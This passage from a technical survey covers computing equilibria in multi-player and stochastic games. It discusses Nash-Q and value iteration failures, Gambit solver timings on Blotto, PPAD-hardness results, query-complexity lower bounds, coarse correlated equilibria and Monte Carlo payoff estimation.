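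Σ u(a, a₋ᵢ) · x₁(a₁) · … · xₙ(aₙ),

where the sum runs over the others' joint actions and the product leaves out player i. The indifference conditions are therefore polynomials of degree n − 1. Each player's probabilities also appear in the conditions of all the others, so the systems no longer separate.

A three-player version of the stage game above shows the difference. A sharer gets 4 if all three share and 0 otherwise, and a grabber gets 3 if both others share and 1 otherwise. If each player shares with probability p, both others share with probability p², so sharing earns 4p² on average and grabbing earns 3p² + (1 − p²). These are equal when 2p² = 1, which gives p = 1/√2, or about 0.707. The payoffs are whole numbers in both versions, but p was 1/2 with two players and is irrational with three.

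On the largest supports in four-player Blotto, the equations are cubic and have 260 free probabilities, 65 for each player. A polynomial system can also have many isolated solutions. *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (Turocy, 2016) uses an example with three players and two actions each that has nine equilibria, the most isolated equilibria possible at that size. Turocy, one of Gambit's developers, says that every available method for such games has theoretical or practical limitations.

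In theory, a program could avoid the polynomials by converting the game into a two-player one. This conversion takes polynomial time for any game with three or more players, and the equilibria of the two-player game yield approximate equilibria of the original. Gemp and colleagues reject this for large games because the two-player game becomes far too big. They quote a textbook that describes the many-player problem as "often hopelessly impractical to solve exactly".

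### Solving every stage game exactly

*Exact Nash value iteration* extends Shapley's repeated passes to general-sum games. Each pass does the following at every state:

1. Build the stage game from the current guesses of the continuation values, with a payoff for every player and joint action.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of that stage game, for instance by enumerating supports.
3. Replace each player's guess for the state with the player's payoff in that equilibrium.

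Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, developed a version that learns from play. Their algorithm, Nash-Q, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and joint action. When the players take joint action a in state s, receive r and arrive in s′, each estimate moves part of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · Σ σ(a′) · Q(s′, a′)).

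Here σ is an equilibrium of the stage game at s′, the sum is over the joint actions at s′, and α is the step size.

Both versions have the same problems as the other enumerations. With 7 players, 10 actions and 100 states, the estimates consist of 7 billion numbers, and each pass of value iteration has to solve 100 stage games, each with about 10²¹ combinations of supports. Bakhtin and colleagues regard computing an exact stage-game equilibrium in Diplomacy as infeasible and instead compute one over a small set of candidate actions.

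The method is also unreliable in small games. Hu and Wellman prove that Nash-Q converges if the stage games that arise during learning satisfy certain restrictions. They then tested it on two small two-player grid games that violated those restrictions. Learning always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium Q-values, but it sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Some failures therefore come from having to choose among equilibria, as in Share or Grab.

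The keep-or-send game has a different problem, since it has only one stationary equilibrium. At that equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to player 1 in state 1. Player 2 has no choice there, so every mixture of the two actions is an equilibrium of the stage game. The stage game alone therefore doesn't determine the correct probability of 2/3.

That probability makes player 2 willing to randomise in state 2, which requires sending to be worth 4, the same as keeping. At the equilibrium, state 1 is worth 4 to player 2 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends, or 4 + 2p if player 1 sends with probability p. Sending gives player 2 no immediate reward, so 0.75 · (4 + 2p) must equal 4, which gives p = 2/3.

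If player 2 receives 0.25 instead of 0 both when player 1 keeps and when player 2 sends, the condition becomes 0.25 + 0.75 · (4 + 2p) = 4, so p = 1/2. The equilibrium Q-values are the same as before for both players and all actions, but the equilibrium policy is different. A program that derives its policy from the Q-values alone must give the same policy for both games, so it is wrong about at least one.

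Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has such a twin. Their result covers methods that store only Q-values, and they note that storing state values as well might avoid the problem. In this example it would, because state 1 is worth 16/3 to player 2 in the original game and 5 in the altered one, and p can be calculated from either value.

The passes never converge when run on the original game. Starting from guesses of zero, both players keep. Player 1 then switches to sending, player 2 does the same, player 1 goes back to keeping, and so does player 2. This is the same cycle as the four deterministic policies in the table, except that the procedure spends two passes in a row on the policy where both players keep, so the choices repeat every five passes. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that, from this starting point, no rule for selecting stage-game equilibria makes the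 values converge to those of the true equilibrium.

One proposal is to accept the cycle as a solution. In a *cyclic equilibrium*, the players repeat a fixed sequence of stationary policies, and no player can gain by deviating at any point. The players all have to know where they are in the cycle to follow it.

In their experiments, value iteration found cycles much more reliably than stationary equilibria. In the turn-taking games, it converged to a cycle of at most 100 policies 99.99% of the time. Of the games where it failed to find a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic one, and enumerating the policies found one in the other 52%.

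In 26% of two-player games with simultaneous moves, 10 states and 3 actions, none of the tested selection rules reached a stationary equilibrium. One rule reached a cycle about 99% of the time, though its cycles consist of correlated equilibria, which need a shared signal. All these games were tiny, with random rewards and deterministic transitions, so the percentages may not carry over to larger or more structured games.

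### When the table fits in memory and solvers still fail

The 76 million payoffs of four-player Blotto take up roughly 300 megabytes, which any laptop can store. The table for a typical Diplomacy turn would have to cover about 10⁴⁶ joint actions, too many to write down. A faster solver could fix the Blotto problem but would not help with Diplomacy if it had to read the full table first.

Several classical methods find equilibria without listing supports. The Govindan-Wilson method changes the payoffs so that the game has a single known equilibrium, then gradually removes the change while tracking the equilibrium. Gambit's logit solver gives each player a bonus for randomising and follows the equilibrium as the bonus shrinks. Simplicial subdivision searches a grid of mixed strategies whose size grows exponentially with the number of actions. Other methods minimise a function that is zero only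 at an equilibrium, but they can get stuck at a point where it is not zero.

All these methods need expected payoffs, and computing those exactly means summing over the table repeatedly. Even approximate equilibria are PPAD-complete to compute in general, so probably no method is fast on every game.

The published timings for the two Blotto games come from tests in 2022 and 2023 by groups led by Gemp. Both tests gave the solvers a one-hour limit.

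| Gambit method | 4 players, 66 actions | 3 players, 286 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pure-equilibrium search | 45 seconds (2023) | 72 seconds (2023) |
| Support enumeration | 36 pure equilibria (2022), nothing within the hour (2023) | 73 seconds, pure equilibria only (2023) |
| Govindan-Wilson | Nothing within the hour (both), about 53,000 hours estimated for a full run | Nothing within the hour (2023) |
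| Logit | Nothing within the hour (both), approximate equilibrium after 101 minutes in a separate run | Nothing within the hour (2023) |
| Three other methods | Nothing within the hour (both) | Nothing within the hour (2023) |

The 53,000 hours, or about six years, is an estimate that Gemp and colleagues attribute to correspondence with Gambit's main developer, not a measured runtime. The 101-minute logit run stopped at a temperature of 1, where the bonus for randomising is still large, and returned strategies with a NashConv of 0.066. Gemp and colleagues' sampling method reached a lower NashConv in about three minutes.

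The two tests gave different results for support enumeration on the four-player game. Gemp and colleagues ran it in 2022 with an optional setting, while the 2023 paper does not list its settings. Neither paper explains the difference. In both tests, the solvers that returned anything within the hour returned only pure equilibria, which the 45-second search also finds.

Two-player games of similar size are much easier to solve. Gemp and colleagues report that current solvers take several seconds on AlphaStar's game with 888 actions per player. Four-player Blotto has only about 24 times as many joint actions, but the estimated running time of Govindan-Wilson is tens of millions of times longer. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the extra players because StarCraft is also zero-sum, which allows simpler methods.

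These timings are also dated. Both papers cite Gambit 16.0.1, from 2016, and the changelog in the Gambit Project's *Install* page shows that most of the solvers have changed since then:

- Version 16.2.0 (April 2024) fixed cases in which the logit solver got stuck or reversed direction, and cases in which support enumeration looped forever. It also corrected or reworked four of the other methods.
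- Version 16.3.0 (January 2025) made support enumeration follow an ordering by Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, whose search methods are among those that Gemp and colleagues say seem to scale better.
- Version 16.6.0 (March 2026) stopped support enumeration from spending a very long time on some supports that another part of the search covers anyway.
- Version 17.0.0-beta.1 (September 2026) added another method that tracks an equilibrium along a path, due to Herings and Peeters.

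The 53,000 hours and 101 minutes come from old software, and the changelog gives no new timings for Blotto. Current versions could be much faster or find equilibria that the old ones missed, but the number of supports to search, 3 × 10⁷⁹, is the same in every version.

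## What is provably hard, and what weaker equilibria avoid

A faster release of Gambit would not settle whether any method can find an equilibrium quickly in every game. Complexity theory addresses that question by comparing an algorithm's worst-case running time with the length of its input. An algorithm counts as efficient if that time is at most a polynomial in the length.

This convention can mislead in games with many players. The payoff table for thirty players with two actions each has about 32 billion numbers. An algorithm that reads the table once takes time exponential in the number of players n but linear in the length of the input, so "exponential in n" may mean only that the table is long. Table length does not explain the difficulty of two-player games, where 100 actions each give a table of only 20,000 numbers. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium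 of every two-player game, and there is good evidence that none exists.

### PPAD and the End of the Line

Finding a Nash equilibrium cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which few researchers expect, so the usual way of showing that a problem is hard does not work here. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula is NP-complete. Suppose we could translate every formula into a game whose equilibria all reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. Every finite game has an equilibrium, so even an unsatisfiable formula would give a game with one, and that equilibrium would be a short, checkable proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. NP would then equal co-NP. Deng and colleagues conclude that finding a Markov perfect equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-hard.

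Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for problems whose solutions always exist because of a certain counting argument. Its central problem, End of the Line, concerns a directed graph whose nodes are the n-bit strings. Two short programs (formally, circuits) describe the graph. S proposes a successor for each node, and P proposes a predecessor. An edge runs from u to v exactly when S(u) = v and P(v) = u.

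Each node then has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated nodes. The all-zeros node has an outgoing edge but no incoming one, so a path starts there. The task is to find any other node at which a path starts or ends. The path from the all-zeros node must end at such a node, because the graph is finite and returning to an earlier node would give that node an incoming edge it can't have.

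Following the path always works, but it may take a long time, because 100 bits give about 10³⁰ nodes even if the two programs fit on a page. A problem is in PPAD if we can translate it into End of the Line in polynomial time, and it is *PPAD-complete* if every problem in PPAD translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD.

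Finding the end of the particular path that starts at the all-zeros node is PSPACE-complete, which probably makes it far harder than finding an arbitrary end. Similarly, Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium that pays the players at least a given amount. Finding some equilibrium of Share or Grab is easier than finding the best one.

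### Markov perfect equilibria are in the same class

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and also Chen, Deng and Teng, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete. This holds even with only two players and an allowed error that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

Deng and colleagues extended this to stochastic games. They proved that, given a stochastic game and a whole number L, it is PPAD-complete to find stationary policies where no player can gain more than 1/L at any state by deviating. Hardness follows immediately because a stochastic game with one state and a discount factor of 0 is a one-shot game.

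The other half, that the problem is in PPAD, takes more work. Rewriting the stochastic game as a one-shot game, with every deterministic policy as an action, would make it exponentially larger. Deng and colleagues instead adapt a function that Nash used in an existence proof. For each player i, state s and action a, let gᵢ(s, a) be the amount by which the player's value at s would rise if the player always chose a there, or 0 if it would not rise. The function f changes every probability to

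(πᵢ(s, a) + gᵢ(s, a)) / (1 + Σ gᵢ(s, b)), with the sum over all of the player's actions b.

The function adds probability to actions that would improve on the current policy, then divides so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. In Share or Grab, suppose both players Share with probability 0.5. State X is then worth about 1.71 to each of them. Always Sharing would earn 1.33 and always Grabbing would earn 2, so Grab has a gain of 0.29 and Share has none. The function therefore lowers the probability of sharing from 0.5 to about 0.39. Starting from 0.9, it raises the probability to about 0.907. It leaves the three equilibria, 0, 0.781 and 1, unchanged.

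Deng and colleagues prove that the fixed points of f are exactly the Markov perfect equilibria in every stochastic game, and that any point that f changes only slightly is an approximate equilibrium. Applying f repeatedly does not reliably find such a point, because the sequence may not converge.

The link to End of the Line comes from cutting the space of policies into small cells. The simplest case is one player's mixture over three actions, which we can draw as a point in a triangle:

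1. Cut the triangle into many small triangles, and label each corner with an action that has positive probability there and whose probability f does not increase.
2. If a small triangle has all three labels, none of the three probabilities can rise by much near it. Since they add up to 1, none can fall by much either, so f barely moves the points there.
3. Call a side with the labels 1 and 2 a door. A small triangle with labels 1, 2 and 3 has exactly one door, and every other small triangle has none or two.
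4. Walk in through a door on the outer edge and keep leaving each triangle by its other door. The walk ends inside the triangle or goes back out through another outer door. There is an odd number of outer doors, so at least one walk ends inside, in a small triangle with all three labels.

Small triangles correspond to nodes of the graph, and doors correspond to edges. The cells have to be tiny because f can greatly magnify small differences. For two players with 100 states, 10 actions, payoffs up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound from Deng and colleagues allows f to stretch differences by a factor of up to 1.8 × 10¹¹. The number of cells is therefore enormous, but End of the Line needs only a short program that finds a cell's neighbours.

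In this sense, adding states and time doesn't make the worst case harder. If a polynomial-time algorithm existed for Nash equilibria in two-player one-shot games, one would also exist for approximate Markov perfect equilibria with any number of players, with running time measured against the size of the full payoff table. The translation is useless in practice for the same reason that converting Blotto into a two-player game is useless.

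### When players take turns

Approximating Markov perfect equilibria is PPAD-hard even in turn-based games, where only one player has a choice at each state. Daskalakis and colleagues proved this for games with only two players, a constant discount factor and a constant error. A constant error makes the problem easier in one-shot two-player games, but a stochastic game can have many states, and a player who must choose separately at each one can act much like many separate players.

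In their 2025 paper on turn-based games, Hansen and Nie gave a simpler proof of this hardness. They also showed that in the two-player case, where an exact stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities always exists, finding one is PPAD-complete.

Some games with three or more players have only irrational equilibria, so computing an exact equilibrium is a different problem than it is with two players. Hansen and Nie proved that with four players it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. Nobody has shown that this decision problem is even in NP, because two such sums can agree to a very large number of digits. The exact complexity for three or more players is still open. Computing an approximate equilibrium remains in PPAD for any number of players.

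Two-player zero-sum games are much easier. For a fixed discount factor, Shapley's repeated passes give good approximations in polynomial time, but the number of passes grows as the discount factor approaches 1. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 690 passes at 0.99 and about 6,900 at 0.999. Each extra digit in the discount factor can multiply the work by ten, so the running time is not polynomial in the length of the input.

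For the turn-based version, this gap was open for decades until OpenAI narrowed it in October 2026. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm for games in which two opposed players care about their average payoff per round. The algorithm finds the states where the value to the maximising player is at least zero. For an input of L bits, it takes about 2^(c(log L)²) steps, where c is a constant. This bound is *quasipolynomial*, meaning it grows slightly faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. It extends to discounted games because Andersson and Miltersen showed that the two kinds of game can be translated into each other in polynomial time.

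Lu and colleagues give an algorithm for games with k states where chance decides the next move. It takes N^(O(2^k)) steps for a game of size N, which is polynomial for any fixed k, but with ten such states the exponent is on the order of a thousand. Neither result covers general-sum payoffs, so the PPAD-hardness above still applies.

### How rough an approximation has to be

In *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies* (2003), Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-player one-shot game with payoffs between 0 and 1 has an approximate equilibrium in which each player randomises evenly over a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. With m actions per player and an error of ε, a list of 12 · ln(m)/ε² entries is enough. For constant ε, trying all such lists takes quasipolynomial time, so finding an approximate equilibrium is unlikely to be PPAD-hard.

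This helps little in practice. For AlphaStar's game, with 888 actions and an error of 0.1, the list would have about 8,100 entries, nine times the number of actions.

Rubinstein, in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that for some small constant error, no algorithm can do much better than quasipolynomial time if an assumption called PPAD-ETH holds. The assumption is that End of the Line takes roughly exponential time in the length of its two programs. The proof left open whether larger errors might be easy. Polynomial-time algorithms do exist for large errors, but their guarantees weaken with every player:

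| Players | Error that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.31 |
| 3 | about 0.50 |
| 4 | about 0.67 |
| 7 | about 0.83 |

The two-player figure is from Li and Li, and the three-player figure is from Li, Li and Deng. The others follow from a rule by Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha, which turns an error of α for r players into 1/(2 − α) for r + 1 players. An error of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a very weak guarantee.

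*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this decline is probably unavoidable. Under PPAD-ETH, for any constant error below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm achieves that error. This holds even when all payoffs are 0 or 1 and a fixed share of the players can gain more than that error by deviating.

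The proof turns a game G that is hard to solve accurately into a game H that is hard to solve even roughly. Each player of H submits a sequence of t joint actions of G, one per round. In every round, a filter scores the submitted joint actions by how well each component would do against the other players' submissions. It then cuts the weights of players whose joint actions score low until the total weight falls to a fixed fraction q. A player receives a payoff of 1 if the filter never cuts that player's weight and 0 otherwise.

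At most a share qᵗ of the players can win, so the average payoff is tiny whatever they do (below 0.001 with q = 1/2 and ten rounds). But if the submissions do not reveal an approximate equilibrium of G, any player could deviate by submitting the top-scoring joint action in each round, which would almost certainly win and gain them almost 1. Any strategies that leave the players with less to gain by deviating must therefore reveal an approximate equilibrium of G.

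### Which assumptions still stand

All the hardness results so far are conditional. If P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm, because a proposed end of a line is easy to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes P versus NP as still open on 3 December 2026. He believes the two classes differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Concluding that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, since PPAD could be easy even if NP is not.

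Cryptography offers further evidence that PPAD is hard. Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues proved in *PPAD is as hard as LWE and iterated squaring* (2022) that a fast algorithm for PPAD would solve one of two problems whose hardness cryptographers rely on: solving linear equations with small random errors, or speeding up a long chain of squarings. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) gives a similar argument for finding Tarski fixed points. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues had already shown that this problem is in PPAD and that a fast algorithm for it would solve Shapley's zero-sum games. The cryptographic result makes it seem unlikely that this approach will give a fast algorithm for those games, but it does not show that the games themselves are hard.

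One well-known assumption did fall in 2026. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-part clauses is satisfiable, and it holds that every algorithm for n variables needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some constant ε > 0. OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published another. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

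2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The same algorithms work for clauses of any fixed length, so they also refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. They have no practical use yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this design can beat the best earlier ones on formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

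The new algorithms also solve End of the Line faster, because it translates into a 3SAT formula whose length is proportional to that of the two programs. This does not refute PPAD-ETH. Deng and colleagues (2026) point out that its usual formulation assumes an exponent of n only up to factors that are powers of log n, and the new saving is smaller than such a factor. A stricter version without that allowance would now be false.

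Other equilibrium results did rest on the refuted hypothesis. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein used it in 2015 to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff takes quasipolynomial time. Their reduction turns a formula with n variables into a game whose size N is roughly 2^√n. Brunner and colleagues recommend replacing the refuted hypothesis with a weaker one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is equivalent to assuming that 3SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. Since log N is about √n, the 2015 argument under this hypothesis still rules out running times of N^((log N)^(1−δ)) for every constant δ > 0, a slightly weaker bound than the original.

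OpenAI's earlier release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brings P versus NP closer to a solution. Two groups of papers in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) are relevant to computing equilibria. One contains the algorithm for zero-sum games in which players take turns. The other proves the *PCP theorem for PPAD*, a conjecture since 2016. Under this theorem, some PPAD-complete problems built from many small constraints stay hard even if a solution may violate a small constant fraction of them.

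The new theorem strengthens a result by Daskalakis and colleagues, who proved that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to approximate if no player may gain much by deviating at any state. Their proof for a weaker notion, which limits only the expected gain from a random starting state, relied on the conjecture because a small average gain still allows large gains at a few states. With the new theorem, the hardness result for this notion needs no unproved assumption except that PPAD is hard.

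### An unconditional bound on payoff queries

We can prove stronger results about algorithms that learn about a game only by naming a joint action and receiving every player's payoff for it. We can count their queries instead of computing steps, so we don't need any assumption about P or PPAD.

Babichenko (2016), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, studied games with n players and two actions each. He proved that for some constant ε > 0, every query algorithm, even a randomized one, needs a number of queries exponential in n to find an *ε-well-supported* equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every action a player uses must have an expected payoff within ε of the best action's. This is stricter than an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, which allows a player to use a bad action occasionally.

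Chen, Cheng and Tang (2017) extended an almost exponential bound to ordinary epsilon-Nash equilibria. Rubinstein's bound is fully exponential, and it holds even if a constant fraction of the players can gain more than epsilon by deviating.

Babichenko's argument starts from a long, random, hidden path through the corners of an N-dimensional cube. An algorithm that can only ask about one corner at a time needs exponentially many questions to find the end of the path. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis had shown how to turn such a path into a continuous function f from the cube to itself that moves every point a noticeable distance, except near the end of the path. Evaluating f at a point requires only the nearby part of the path, so finding a point that f barely moves takes exponentially many evaluations.

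The remaining step is a game whose equilibria reveal such a point:

1. For each of the N dimensions, create k "x-players" and k "y-players", where k is a constant. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the shares of the x-players and y-players for dimension i who choose action 1.
2. The j-th x-player in dimension i receives yᵢ − j/k for choosing 1 and nothing for choosing 0. The j-th y-player receives f(x)ᵢ − j/k for choosing 1 and nothing for choosing 0.
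3. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, an x-player chooses 1 for certain if j/k is more than ε below the expected value of yᵢ, and 0 for certain if it is more than ε above. Only a few players in between can randomise, so xᵢ always stays close to the expected yᵢ.
4. For the same reason, yᵢ stays close to the expected f(x)ᵢ. Since x hardly varies and f changes gradually, f(x) is close to x.

An equilibrium therefore gives a point that f barely moves. Each payoff query requires only one evaluation of f, so an algorithm that needed few queries would also find the end of the path with few evaluations. The game has n = 2kN players, so a bound exponential in N is also exponential in n.

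The bound also limits how fast players can learn. Players who adjust their strategies only in response to the payoffs they observe are running a query algorithm, so in some games they take exponentially long to reach an approximate equilibrium.

A game with n players and two actions each has 2ⁿ joint actions, so the number of queries in the theorem is still polynomial in the size of the table, and the bound is not very informative for a game with seven players. The theorem also does not apply to algorithms that can read and exploit the game's rules. However, Rubinstein proved that the problem is PPAD-hard for games with short descriptions.

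*Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Göös and Rubinstein, 2018) covers games with few players and many actions. It proves that two players with m actions each, who know only their own payoffs, must exchange nearly m² bits to find an equilibrium with a small constant error. An algorithm that made far fewer payoff queries would let the players find one by exchanging fewer bits than that, so in the worst case an algorithm must query almost the whole payoff table. With 10²⁰ actions per player, that is about 10⁴⁰ queries. Methods for games of that size can succeed only if the game has structure they can exploit.

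### Coarse correlated equilibria in one-shot games

Coarse correlated equilibria avoid most of these barriers because their conditions are linear in the distribution μ over joint actions, whereas the conditions for a Nash equilibrium multiply the players' separate probabilities.

With seven players and ten actions each, the linear program for a coarse correlated equilibrium has 10 million unknowns, one per joint action. It has only 71 constraints, one for each of the 70 fixed actions that a player might prefer and one that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A linear program with a solution always has one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints, so some coarse correlated equilibrium uses at most 71 of the 10 million joint actions. In four-player Blotto, 265 of the 19 million joint actions are enough.

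If each player uses a no-regret method, which does nearly as well over time as the best fixed action in hindsight, the frequencies of their joint actions approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. Players can therefore find an approximate one without writing down the linear program. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Nisan, 2013) shows that randomised algorithms can do this with a number of queries polynomial in n, but that finding a correlated equilibrium takes exponentially many queries if the algorithm is deterministic or the answer must be exact.

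### The curse of multiagents

In a stochastic game with a fixed last round, an algorithm can work backwards from that round, computing a coarse correlated equilibrium of each stage game. An endless game with discount factor γ can be cut off after about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds with a small error ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is about 460 rounds. The resulting policy is *time-dependent*, meaning it can prescribe different behaviour in the same state at different rounds.

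Learning such a policy from play is harder, because the players don't know the payoffs or transition probabilities and have to explore. A method like Nash-Q, which estimates a value for every joint action, needs at least one sample of each. With seven players and ten actions each, that is 10 million samples per state. The number of samples grows with the product of the sizes of the players' action sets, which is called the *curse of multiagents*.

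*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids it by not estimating the values of joint actions. It stores one value V(s) for each player, state and round. Whenever play reaches a state, it does the following:

1. Each player draws an action from that player's own mixed strategy for this state and round.
2. Each player observes the payoff and the next state, and moves V(s) part of the way towards the payoff plus the value of the next state, with a bonus that encourages exploration.
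3. Each player updates the mixed strategy with a no-regret method, using only the player's own action and payoff.

Each player treats the others as part of a changing environment. The number of games the players need grows in proportion to the size of the largest individual action set, which is 10 in the example instead of 10 million. Jin and colleagues give a bound of about H⁵ · S · A/ε² games, ignoring logarithmic factors, for H rounds, S states and at most A actions per player.

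Under the learned policy, however, the players' behaviour depends on more than the current state and round. At each round, they jointly pick an earlier visit to the current state and replay the strategies they used then, and what they do next depends on which visits they picked before.

Daskalakis and colleagues removed this complication with an algorithm that learns policies depending only on the state and the round. The number of samples it needs grows linearly with the number of players. It fixes the policies for later rounds first, then learns the earlier ones against them, so the players no longer have to remember which past visit they are replaying. The players can run it separately but must share a source of random numbers.

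These results help with many players but much less with combinatorial action sets. If a single player has 10²⁰ actions, drawing samples in proportion to the size of that player's own action set is still infeasible.

### Why the policies have to depend on time

Stationary policies would be simpler, but Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding stationary coarse correlated equilibria is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns. This is surprising because coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute in one-shot games.

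In a turn-based game, only one player acts at each state, so a mediator has no simultaneous choices to coordinate. If the policy is stationary, players also can't coordinate through the round number or the history. Every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and finding one is as hard as finding a stationary Nash equilibrium.

| Policy depends on | Computing one when the game is known | Learning one from play |
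|---|---|---|
| State only | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| State and round | Polynomial time | Polynomial number of samples |
| Whole history | Polynomial time | Polynomial number of samples |

In one-shot games, players who each run a no-regret method reach a coarse correlated equilibrium just by playing. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that, if PPAD is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm lets independent players do the same in a stochastic game when a deviating player may react to everything that has happened so far. This holds even if the game is known and the number of players is small and fixed. If the game is unknown, any algorithm must play it a number of times exponential in the number of players, however much computation it uses.

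Independent learners who play T games produce a mixture of T sets of independent policies, one per game. Foster and colleagues show that finding a coarse correlated equilibrium of this form is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the players repeat a one-shot game for many rounds, and a mediator secretly picks one of the T sets for them to follow. After a number of rounds that grows only with log T, a player who watches the others can predict their behaviour about as well as if the pick were public. The player can then choose best responses to the others' independent strategies. In a coarse correlated equilibrium this brings no gain, so the players must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in most rounds, and an algorithm can extract it.

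V-learning does not contradict this, because its players draw new shared random numbers at every round. Writing the resulting joint policy as a mixture of independent policies could take exponentially many of them.

Allowing correlation does not always make the problem easy. In a *normal-form correlated equilibrium* of a stochastic game, a mediator gives each player a complete plan before the game starts. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) derives the PPAD-hardness of computing such equilibria from the hardness of computing a restricted kind of correlated equilibrium in games with pairwise payoffs, where each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. In the games the proof constructs, the players' separate strategies in any such correlated equilibrium form an approximate Nash equilibrium of a game that is already hard to solve.

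### What the weaker target gives up

A coarse correlated equilibrium can also be a poor prediction of sensible play. Suppose two friends each go to a café or a park, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet. Either can walk for free or take a taxi that costs 0.2. A mediator flips a coin to pick the place and always tells both to take a taxi there.

Following this advice earns each friend 0.8. A friend who committed in advance to walking to the café would earn only 0.5, because the other friend goes there half the time. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both friends always waste money on a taxi. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a friend who has heard the advice would do better to walk to the same place.

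The friends' joint equilibrium also depends on the coin. If each picks a place independently with the same probabilities, they meet only half the time and earn 0.3 on average. Either could then gain 0.2 by walking, so NashConv is 0.4 and their separate strategies are not an equilibrium.

This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games. Let v be the first player's expected payoff in a coarse correlated equilibrium. No fixed action earns the first player more than v against the second player's separate strategy, and no fixed action of the second player holds the first player below v against the first player's separate strategy. The separate strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the players do not need the coin.

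In other games, players need some way to coordinate, such as a shared signal. The signal can be a traffic light, a public random number, or the round number in a time-dependent policy. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in 2000 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, two players can replace a mediator with encrypted messages sent before the game. Most of the Diplomacy experiments cited here use the "no-press" variant, which forbids messages between players, so each player has to choose orders without knowing which joint action the others have in mind.

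## Sampling payoffs and actions instead of listing them

The query bounds above limit how quickly an algorithm can find an equilibrium, but estimating a player's expected payoff against given strategies is much easier. That payoff is an average over the other players' joint actions, so a random sample can estimate it without covering them all, just as a poll of a thousand voters can estimate opinion in a large country.

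Sampling therefore removes most of the computation added by having many opponents. It helps much less when a player has many actions, because the algorithm still has to find the good ones.

### Estimating an expected payoff

In a seven-player game with 888 actions per player, the exact expected payoff of a single action is a sum over 888⁶, or about 5 × 10¹⁷, joint actions of the other six players. A *Monte Carlo* estimate avoids this sum by drawing one action for each opponent from that opponent's mixed strategy, computing the payoff, and averaging over many such draws.

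Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of N draws is wrong by t or more is at most

2 · exp(−2Nt²).

For an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this gives N = ln(40)/0.005, or about 740 draws. The number of joint actions does not appear in the formula. A joint action that the opponents play once in a million rounds will probably be missing from the sample, but it can change the expected payoff by at most one millionth.

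The number of draws grows with 1/t², where t is the error, so an error of 0.005 takes about 74,000 draws. The same method works for a whole stochastic game if the policies are fixed. Playing the game to the end 740 times from a state is enough to estimate that state's value to within 5% of the range of possible total payoffs.

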